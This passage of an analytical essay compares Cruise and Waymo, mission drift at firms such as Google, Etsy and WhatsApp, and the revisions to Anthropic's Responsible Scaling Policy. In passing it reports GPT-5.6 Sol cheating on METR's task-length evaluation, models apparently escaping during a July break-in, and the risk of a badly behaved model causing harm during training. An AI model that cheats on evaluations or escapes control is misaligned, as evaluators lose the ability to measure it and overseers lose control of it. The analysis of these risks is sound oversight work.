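California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise had failed to make the dragging clear to officials. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. The loss of trust probably hurt Cruise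 more than the crash, which a human driver had started.

Alphabet's Waymo expanded more slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and did not open to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta followed over the next year. In 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and about 80% fewer with any injury. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but others can check them because it has published its method in a scientific journal and has to report crashes to a federal regulator.

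In this industry, the slower company, Waymo, outlasted two faster ones, partly because Uber and Cruise bore most of the damage themselves. California took away Cruise's permits and left Waymo's alone. In the two-firm example, if only the firm that causes an accident loses money, the loss needed to make care the better choice falls by about two-thirds. Against a fast rival, a careful firm lowers its own chance of causing an accident from 5% to 0.4%, so care is better when 0.046*L* exceeds 25.4, where *L* is the loss. *L* must therefore be above about 552, compared with 1,588 when both firms shared the harm. A regulator that can single out the company responsible gives each company a much stronger reason to be careful than a general fear of scandal does.

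Three companies are a small sample, and Waymo could be patient because it had a long head start and Alphabet's money. Caution also doesn't guarantee survival. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, even though it had no comparable scandal.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Regulators can measure a self-driving car's safety in crashes per mile and compare it with that of human drivers, but this takes a lot of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's 127 million miles are enough to draw some conclusions about injuries but few about deaths.

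AI capability has no standard unit like the mile, and testers can disagree widely about what a single model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol by the length of the software tasks it could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. If specialists can't agree on such a number, a careful developer will find it hard to prove to customers or regulators that its extra testing was worth the wait.

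Failures are also easier to notice and trace with self-driving cars than with chatbots. When Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, cameras on the buses recorded it, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. If someone used a chatbot to help plan an attack, investigators might never find out which chatbot it was, or even that one was involved, and the company responsible would then avoid the kind of loss that ended Cruise.

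Waymo could open one city at a time, whereas a general release makes a new model available worldwide on the same day. The nearest equivalent to Waymo's approach is a limited release to selected customers, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview. But a few customers can reveal only some of the ways millions of others will misuse a model, and harm from an accident with a very capable model may spread further than harm from a car crash.

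AI developers also don't need a launch permit that a state could later suspend. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that a US export control order led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, but the government's grounds were national security. A company can't avoid such an order by testing for longer, so it doesn't reward care the way California's decision did.

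The comparison is stronger on the danger of the tests themselves. The car that killed Herzberg was a test vehicle, and she was not a customer. Hugging Face was in a similar position in the July break-in. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who likened the break-in to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and badly behaved model could already do harm during training. If he is right, a developer could give outside testers the full 20 days before every release and still bring them in too late.

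## How missions change as technology firms grow

Most of the pressures on AI developers from investors, suppliers and rivals are only a few years old, so their long-term effects on a mission are hard to observe. Older organisations have faced similar pressures for decades. Scholars have described several ways these pressures can change a mission, and they have measured how often this happens among lenders that make small loans to the poor.

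### How an organisation loses its purpose

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of how an organisation's mission can change in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority was a US government agency founded in 1933 to develop a poor region with dams, electricity and better farming. It needed local support, so it ran its farm programmes through the region's agricultural colleges, whose allies were mostly better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to avert a threat from them. Those outsiders gained influence over farm policy. The agency gave up its plan to keep a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs, and it opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers. It kept making concessions in return for support, without having set out to abandon its mission.

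In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained how outsiders can steer an organisation without joining it. Managers pay most attention to whoever controls a resource they can't do without. A supplier's power depends on how important the resource is, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and how few alternatives there are. By all three measures, suppliers of computing power have a lot of influence over AI developers. Pfeffer and Salancik also predicted that organisations would try to reduce their dependence, and Anthropic's renting of computing power from several competing companies fits that prediction.

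Some organisations have conflicting duties from the start. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines businesses with a social mission, or hybrids, which have to meet both social and commercial goals and answer to more than one group. Wolf and Mair (2019) explain that a differentiated hybrid earns money through one activity and serves its mission through another, while an integrated hybrid does both through a single activity. A company that sells coffee to pay for a school is differentiated, and can drift from its mission by cutting the school's budget. A bank for the poor is integrated, and can drift by changing whom it lends to.

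A safety-minded AI developer's commercial and social work are mostly integrated, because the model it sells is also the one it is trying to make safe. But many of the people its mission is meant to protect are not its customers, unlike the bank's borrowers. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, divides remedies for mission drift into those that separate commercial and social work and those that integrate them, for example by selecting staff carefully and teaching them the organisation's values. Amodei's work on Anthropic's culture belongs to the second group.

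*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) extended the idea of mission drift from social enterprises to all organisations. It defines drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. The authors predict that changes to the core of a business are most likely when money is very scarce or very plentiful. Scarcity makes managers depend on outsiders, and plenty lets them experiment, as when America Online used its fast-rising shares to buy Time Warner. Anthropic has features of both extremes, because it has more than $100 billion in cash but its contracts will cost several times that amount.

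Grimes and colleagues also predict that a company accused of drift will first play the change down, justify it or restate its mission in broader terms, and will change how it is run only if that fails. Outsiders tend to forgive a change that looks deliberate and coordinated. So by Grimes and colleagues' definition, a company that explains a change well has drifted less than one that makes the same change clumsily, even if both do the same harm.

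A change in mission can also be good for an organisation. Grimes (2019) calls it lazy to assume that mission drift must be bad for investors. But Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) objected in *Anchors Aweigh?* that a theory of drift first needs a clear idea of the mission.

### Telling drift from honest revision

An organisation that learns something new should sometimes change its promises. Four questions help to distinguish this from drift:

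- Did the company announce the change? Hiding it suggests that managers expected objections. An announcement is only weak evidence of good faith, since a famous company can rarely hide a change for long.
- Had the company named the reason in advance? If it said beforehand what would change its mind, and that then happened, it is following its earlier policy.
- Did the change cost money or save it? Commercial pressure is a poor explanation for a change that costs money. A change that saves money may still be right.
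- What replaced the old promise? A new promise that protects the same people, and that outsiders can check, suggests revision. Vaguer wording suggests retreat.

No single answer settles whether a change is drift or an honest revision. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of drifting changes and 50% of honest revisions bring in or save money. Someone who thought drift and honest revision equally likely should put the chance of drift at 64% after learning that a change did so (0.9/1.4). Suppose also that companies had not named their reason in advance for 80% of drifting changes and 40% of honest ones. If that is true of this change too, the chance of drift rises to 78%, provided the two answers are independent among drifting changes and among honest ones.

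A change that fails most of these questions is not always drift in the usual sense. A company may openly decide to drop a promise because it has become expensive to keep.

### Lenders to the poor

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later took commercial capital. Some became companies with shareholders, a step somewhat like OpenAI's change of legal form. When the Mexican lender Compartamos listed its shares, a handful of people made $450 million. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, warned that better-off clients would crowd out the poor. Researchers usually test this by measuring average loan size, because poorer people borrow less.

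In *Microfinance mission drift?* (2010), Mersland and Strøm used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas, two other signs of serving the poor, became more common, but the preference for lending to women weakened.

The study also explains when drift should happen. Leaving out deposits and bad debts, a lender's profit per client is its interest margin times the loan, minus the cost of serving the client. Therefore

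average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) / margin.

If a lender has a margin of 25%, and each loan costs it $60 and has to earn a profit of $15, the average loan has to be $300. If investors want a profit of $40, the average loan has to rise to $400, which rules out some poor clients. But if the lender also cuts its cost to $35, the average loan can go back to $300.

The data fitted this account. Lenders with higher profits or higher costs per client made larger loans, and cost had the greater effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in cost went with a rise of 0.85 standard deviations in the average loan, compared with 0.54 for profit. Pressure for profit pushed lenders towards richer clients, but greater efficiency could offset it. The study's main weakness is that the data usually covered only about four years of each lender's history, which makes it better for comparing lenders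 than for following one as it aged.

In *Financial Performance and Outreach*, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch studied 124 lenders in 49 countries. They found that a lender could profit while serving the poor, but that there was a trade-off between profit and serving the very poorest.

Charities that changed their legal form provide stronger evidence of drift. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) followed 66 charities that became shareholder-owned lenders. Their average loan rose from $566 before the change to $1,368 after it, with most of the increase in the year of the change and the year after. Clients also gained, as interest rates, measured by what the lenders earned on their loans, fell from 39.5% to 33.6%. The study attributes 3.9 points of that fall to the change itself. The average number of depositors rose from about 8,000 to 53,000.

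The average loan could have grown without these lenders dropping any clients. If a lender kept all its old clients at $566 and added better-off ones who borrowed $3,000 each, the average would reach $1,368 once the newcomers made up about a third of its clients. Roy Mersland, who worked on both this study and the one from 2010, suggested to the Stanford Social Innovation Review that better funding might let lenders offer the same customers more suitable loans. D'Espallier and colleagues had no control group of similar lenders that remained charities, so they can't rule out that loans would have grown anyway.

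The largest of these studies, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, is less reassuring. It covers 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. For-profit lenders reached about four times as many borrowers as otherwise similar non-profit ones, but they made larger loans and were no more profitable. The loan-size result is shaky because it is significant only at the 10% level and the estimated difference is nearly twice the average loan in the sample. A second measure of how well lenders reached the poor showed no significant difference.

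The choice of measure affects results across microfinance research. Reichert (2018) combined 623 findings from 61 studies in *A meta-analysis examining the nature of trade-offs in microfinance*. Conflicts between social and financial goals appeared more often in studies that measured clients' poverty or the cost of reaching them.

Commercial capital seems to move some lenders towards better-off clients, but the shift is far from automatic and depends a lot on how much the intended clients cost to serve. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an expensive client might be a long safety test that no customer pays for. If the comparison holds, making such tests cheaper could protect the mission at least as well as turning down outside money.

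### Google's motto and its AI Principles

Before founding Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google started selling advertisements in 2000. It listed on the stock market in August 2004 at a valuation of $23 billion. In a letter to investors for the listing, under the motto "Don't be evil", the founders said Google would do good things for the world even if it had to forgo some short-term gains.

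It is very hard to show that a company has broken a motto this broad. The letter also promised, more narrowly, that Google would not accept payment for including anything in its search results. The prospectus said that shops did not pay to appear in its product search. In 2012 Google turned product search into Google Shopping and began charging shops to appear. It argued that shops that paid would keep their information up to date. In 2020 it allowed free listings again.

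In 2018 Google moved "Don't be evil" from the opening of its code of conduct to the last line. The move attracted a lot of attention, but a dispute over military work that spring had more practical effect. Google was helping the US Defense Department's Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. According to leaked emails, staff expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract.

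In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, linked them to the founders' letter. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. Employees had obtained a specific promise from the company, and keeping it meant giving up potential revenue.

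Google dropped the promise less than seven years later, on 4 February 2025, when it published new principles without the section on what it would not build. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. In 2018 Pichai had said that Google would adapt its approach as it learned, but he hadn't named foreign competition as a reason to drop the ban on weapons.

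Google's practice began to change before its written principles did. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion across four companies. The 2018 principles allowed military work other than weapons, so the contract did not violate them, but it gave Google an important customer that might want work the principles excluded. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts this order, with the customer coming before the change in principles. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, an AI contract worth up to $200 million.

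### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012. The nonprofit B Lab grants this certification to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy went public in April 2015 at $16 a share, which valued it at about $1.8 billion, and the price nearly doubled on the first day. Two years later the shares were worth about $11.

In May 2017 the investment firm black-and-white Capital, which held about 2% of Etsy, publicly called on the company to cut costs and consider a sale. Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman the same day. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, then disclosed a combined stake of about 8%. By the end of June Etsy had announced about 230 job cuts, or 22% of its workforce, and it broke up the team responsible for its social values.

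B Lab also required certified companies to adopt a legal form that protects their mission, where state law offered one. For Etsy this meant becoming a public benefit corporation. Silverman announced in November 2017 that the company would not convert and would let its certificate lapse. Etsy adopted its own targets for social and environmental results and later reported on them alongside its accounts.

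Under Etsy's new management, sales on its marketplaces rose from $3.3 billion in 2017 to $13.5 billion in 2021, helped by the pandemic and by acquisitions. But Etsy also raised its fee on each sale from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022, when thousands of sellers went on strike. The new management arguably did more than the old to help small craft businesses find customers, but it gave up on showing that a listed company could hold itself to a higher legal standard. People who disagree about which of these aims was Etsy's mission will also disagree about whether the company drifted from it, which is the difficulty that Varendh-Mansson and colleagues raised.

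### WhatsApp

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009. They refused to carry advertisements and instead charged some users 99 cents a year. In February 2014 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. Koum told users they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication".

The price made this hard to believe. WhatsApp had 450 million users, so Facebook was paying about $42 per user. Even if every user had paid the 99 cents a year and the service had cost nothing to run, the fees would have taken more than 42 years to cover the purchase. Facebook presumably expected to earn money in some other way, or to keep WhatsApp away from its rivals.

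WhatsApp dropped the fee in January 2016. That August it announced it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising there, and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of that use. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 because the company had said during the takeover review that it couldn't reliably match accounts between the two services.

Acton left in 2017 and gave up shares worth about $850 million. He described the dispute the next year in an interview with Parmy Olson, then of Forbes. Acton had proposed charging heavy users a small fee per message, but Facebook's management said this wouldn't grow large enough. The founders' contract let them take all their shares early if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without their consent, but Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring the idea. The clause failed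 to protect the founders because the contract left room to argue about when exploring a plan became acting on it. Koum announced his departure in April 2018, after reported disagreements over data and encryption.

Facebook waited a long time to use its freedom to put advertisements in WhatsApp. Meta introduced the first ones in June 2025, in a separate tab for status updates and channels. Private chats still have none, so Meta has kept Koum's promise if "your communication" means only chats. The advertisements do go against the founders' wider objection to living off advertising. WhatsApp finished encrypting messages from end to end in 2016, under Facebook's ownership.

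### The four questions applied

| Change | Did the company announce it? | Had it named the reason in advance? | Effect on money | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google charges for product listings (2012) | Yes | No | Brought in revenue | Labels on paid results |
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledges (2025) | It published new principles but didn't draw attention to the omission | Only a general willingness to adapt | Opened up more defence work | General promises of oversight and respect for the law |
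| Etsy gives up its certificate (2017) | Yes | Partly, since B Lab's legal condition was known | Avoided the cost of a new legal form | Etsy's own published targets |
| WhatsApp shares data with Facebook (2016) | Yes | No | Helped Facebook sell advertising | A temporary right to opt out |
| WhatsApp carries advertisements (2025) | Yes | No | Brings in revenue | Chats stay free of them |

All five changes helped the companies financially, and none followed fully from a reason the company had given beforehand. Etsy's change comes closest to honest revision, because it replaced an outside standard with targets that outsiders could still check. Google's 2025 change looks most like a retreat, because the company replaced a flat ban with wording that lets it judge each case itself.

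These changes were mostly open decisions, so "drift" describes them poorly. The gradual change came earlier, as Google won military customers and Facebook looked for a way to earn back what it had paid. An outsider who watched only for changes in the text would have noticed it late. The conditions for changing a written commitment such as Anthropic's RSP matter because, without them, a company can almost always find a respectable reason for a change afterwards.

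### Raspberry Pi and the choice of cases

Raspberry Pi makes small, cheap computers. A British charity, the Raspberry Pi Foundation, set up the business to get more young people interested in computing. The company began selling its first model for $35 in 2012 and listed its shares in London in June 2024, when it was valued at about £540 million. It still sold a $35 computer then, about a quarter cheaper than in 2012 after inflation. The charity remained the largest shareholder and had received nearly $50 million of the company's profits since 2013 to spend on teaching.

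During the chip shortage of 2021 to 2023, Raspberry Pi gave industrial customers priority over hobbyists, many of whom couldn't buy a computer at a normal price. Its chief executive, Eben Upton, announced the policy and said those businesses depended on the supply. Industrial customers bought 72% of the computers sold in 2023. In Ebrahim's terms the organisation had become largely differentiated, with a company that earns money and a charity that spends some of it on the mission. That arrangement can survive a change of customers better than WhatsApp's could, because the charity's teaching doesn't depend on who buys the computers. However, the company has been listed for only two and a half years, which is a short time to test the arrangement.

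Far fewer people write about Raspberry Pi's mission than about Google's motto, because a broken promise is usually more newsworthy than a kept one. This distorts the evidence. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies abandon their missions, and that half of those become well-known, compared with 2% of the companies that keep theirs. The well-known companies would then include 50 that abandoned their missions and 18 that kept them. Someone who studied only these companies would conclude that 74% of companies abandon their missions, when the true figure is 10%.

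Another bias works in the opposite direction. A company that turns down profitable work to protect its mission may stay small, sell itself or close, and then it won't appear on a list of large technology firms. Studying only large firms also makes it harder to learn what companies give up by keeping to their missions.

The microfinance studies are less exposed to both problems because they covered hundreds of little-known lenders. Mersland and Strøm's sample still leaned towards organisations under commercial pressure because, as they point out, lenders sought ratings mainly to attract outside funding. That makes the lack of overall drift more impressive.

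## How written safety commitments have changed

Safety frameworks help track a developer's priorities because they record its promises in writing, with dates. Anthropic's is the easiest to follow because the company issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and has kept the old ones online.

### The original promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), by analogy with the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more harm a model could do, the stronger the safeguards it needed against misuse and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it could put the matching safeguards in place, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of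 new models". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the passage.

Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined but promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so it would always know what the next level required before reaching it. It also allowed itself a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

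Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, lists their original aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, governments to have tested practices they could turn into law, and everyone to agree more about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Many readers thought it was, because the threat of a pause gave the policy its force.

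### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, kept the promise but made many of the details more flexible:

- Anthropic now had to test its models thoroughly every six months instead of every three, or whenever the effective computing power behind them had grown fourfold.
- It replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each danger threshold.
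- A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, only further testing.
- A new threshold covered models that could greatly speed up AI research, which made the policy stricter.
- The exception for rivals became much broader. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

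Anthropic (2026) also lists four ways it fell short of version 1.0. It finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to establish the safety margin it had promised in one area. None of these lapses sounds dangerous, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but its response to three of the four included rewriting the policy.

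Version 2.1 followed on 31 March 2025. It added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. Anthropic recorded this in the policy's changelog, but in its web summary it mentioned only a new promise to review all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the dropped promise on 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and wrote *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025). A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not published the "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised.

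Eight days before that release, version 2.2 had narrowed the security requirements for ASL-3. Anthropic no longer had to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer with authorised access. The earlier requirements had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. That is reasonable, but relaxing a requirement days before it applied invites the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet it.

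Still, the policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it deployed them although it wasn't sure that Opus 4 needed them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like the RSP. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and because the commitment was public, all of them knew the work mattered. This is probably the best evidence that a written promise can reduce internal friction over safety work.

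Until February 2026, Anthropic kept describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The phrase appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* and *Version 2.2* (both 2025).

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. The old policy implied that more capable models would be protected against theft by most state-backed attackers. The new policy includes that protection only among its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" by itself.

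Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. At Anthropic's recent pace of two or three leading models every six months, most releases won't have a new Risk Report, but the company must publish a shorter discussion when a model is significantly more capable than those in the last report.

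Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could dramatically speed up research in a field such as AI or weapons development. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve them if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous.

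Anthropic will still delay development in some circumstances, all of which depend on rivals:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures | Yes |
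| A rival has a better safeguard that costs no more than Anthropic's would | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| At least one close rival has weak safety measures, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing beyond its basic plans | No promise to |

The last row follows from the other three, although Anthropic doesn't list it, and is probably the most common situation. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, each with a 70% chance of having strong safety measures, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24%. With two rivals it would be 49%. Each new competitor therefore makes it less likely that Anthropic's promise to delay applies.

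The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards high unless a rival's conduct justified lowering them. Under version 3.0, it needs strong evidence about its rivals before it has to raise its safeguards. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. In those cases, the old policy required it to be strict, while the new one leaves the choice to Anthropic's management.

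### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, made clear that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 followed on 29 April and was stricter because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

The next two versions made important thresholds harder to reach. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon covered models that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team. From 26 May, under version 3.3, the threshold covered only models that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better described the threat it was worried about. A model can give experts a lot of help without replacing them, so Anthropic's finding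 that Mythos 5.1 could not replace such specialists does not show that the model was below the February threshold.

The threshold for automated AI research has more serious consequences, because it also determines which models count as highly capable. Version 3.1 set it at double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must now seem "likely", whereas before it only had to be possible.

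METR's November assessment can be used to estimate how close Anthropic was to the threshold. By the earlier calculation, its rate of progress was 1.9 with AI's help and about 1.18 without it, a ratio of 1.6, or less than double. At the top of METR's range, the rates are 2.8 and 1.36, a ratio of just over 2. So Anthropic had probably not crossed the threshold by that autumn, but was close enough for the exact definition to matter. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved hard to define. That is believable, but the company is defining a threshold that it is approaching.

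Version 3.4 also reduced the number of staff who see full Risk Reports. Previously, all employees with regular security clearance were entitled to unredacted copies. Now Anthropic must give unredacted copies to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with a few deletions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and its own growth as reasons for the change. By November, 200 people were about 4% of its staff. Fewer employees can now check whether the public version leaves out something important.

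### The reasons Anthropic gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops development and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

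Anthropic (2026) adds that the old thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. A company that can't prove its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act. Anthropic had also hoped for more regulation by this point, but found that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

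Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible to achieve. The research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" for a company without government help. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He thought the company could be ready in time only by halting development, possibly for years, or by putting so many resources into security that development would effectively stop.

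Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy made Anthropic's risk assessments less honest. Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company", because it would require a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A Risk Report carries no automatic penalty, so the people writing it should find it easier to admit that the risk is high.

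Commercial pressure is a real problem for strict promises because it can distort a judgment about whether a model has crossed a line. It can also distort a judgment about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, and that judgment is much vaguer. The usual remedy would be to have someone else make the assessment. Version 3.0 moves towards this with outside review, but requires it only in rare cases.

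Karnofsky also argues that AI developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In the two-firm example, he expects the rival to move fast whatever Anthropic does, which makes caution much harder to justify. Commenters in LessWrong's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that he has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Readers who can't check his account of the internal pressures therefore have reason to discount it somewhat, though his financial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong.

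### Broken, weaker or unworkable

Critics of version 3.0 say that Anthropic broke a promise, that the new policy is weaker, and that the old one could never have worked. These complaints are distinct but compatible, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, roughly agrees with all three. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it should never have published, but should be held to account for breaking its promise.

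Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how binding the RSP was. The company had always reserved the right to amend it with the board's approval, and it followed that procedure. But Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Hubinger replies that he was describing what the conditions were, and never said they wouldn't change. Outsiders also had the impression that the policy was binding. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West summarises the old policy as a promise that Anthropic "would stop building" tools it couldn't control. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression.

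Anthropic followed its amendment procedure but broke the promise it had let people believe it was making. The exception for rivals is a weak defence. It would have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold without protections, but Anthropic would then have had to announce that AI had become dangerous. Anthropic replaced the policy before that happened. Version 3.0 acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

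thezvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting this in advance, but sees a pattern. Many people had earlier understood from Anthropic staff that the company would not push AI capabilities forward, and it went on to build some of the most capable models available. He concludes that outsiders should now treat the company's commitments as statements of intent. That seems right for promises about distant situations, though less so for promises such as publishing a report every six months, where a failure would be obvious within weeks.

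Anthropic's new policy is weaker on future safeguards, but the company did not lower any protection already in place, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They expect that dropping the commitment to pause will make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a report of high risk will cause less alarm than a halt would. They also note that the RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and no longer mentions cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing as a possible category. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, though the policy did not require it to.

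Williams and Freund were hostile at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they value the roadmap and the reports, especially the coverage of models in internal use. But they think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals or board approval for its most capable models. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises but not the extra openness.

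Anthropic probably couldn't have met the higher security standards on time, but it could still have kept its promise by pausing, which was the purpose of the promise. The old policy was unworkable only for a company determined to stay among the leaders. Calling it unworkable is therefore only as strong a defence as the argument that the world is safer with Anthropic in front.

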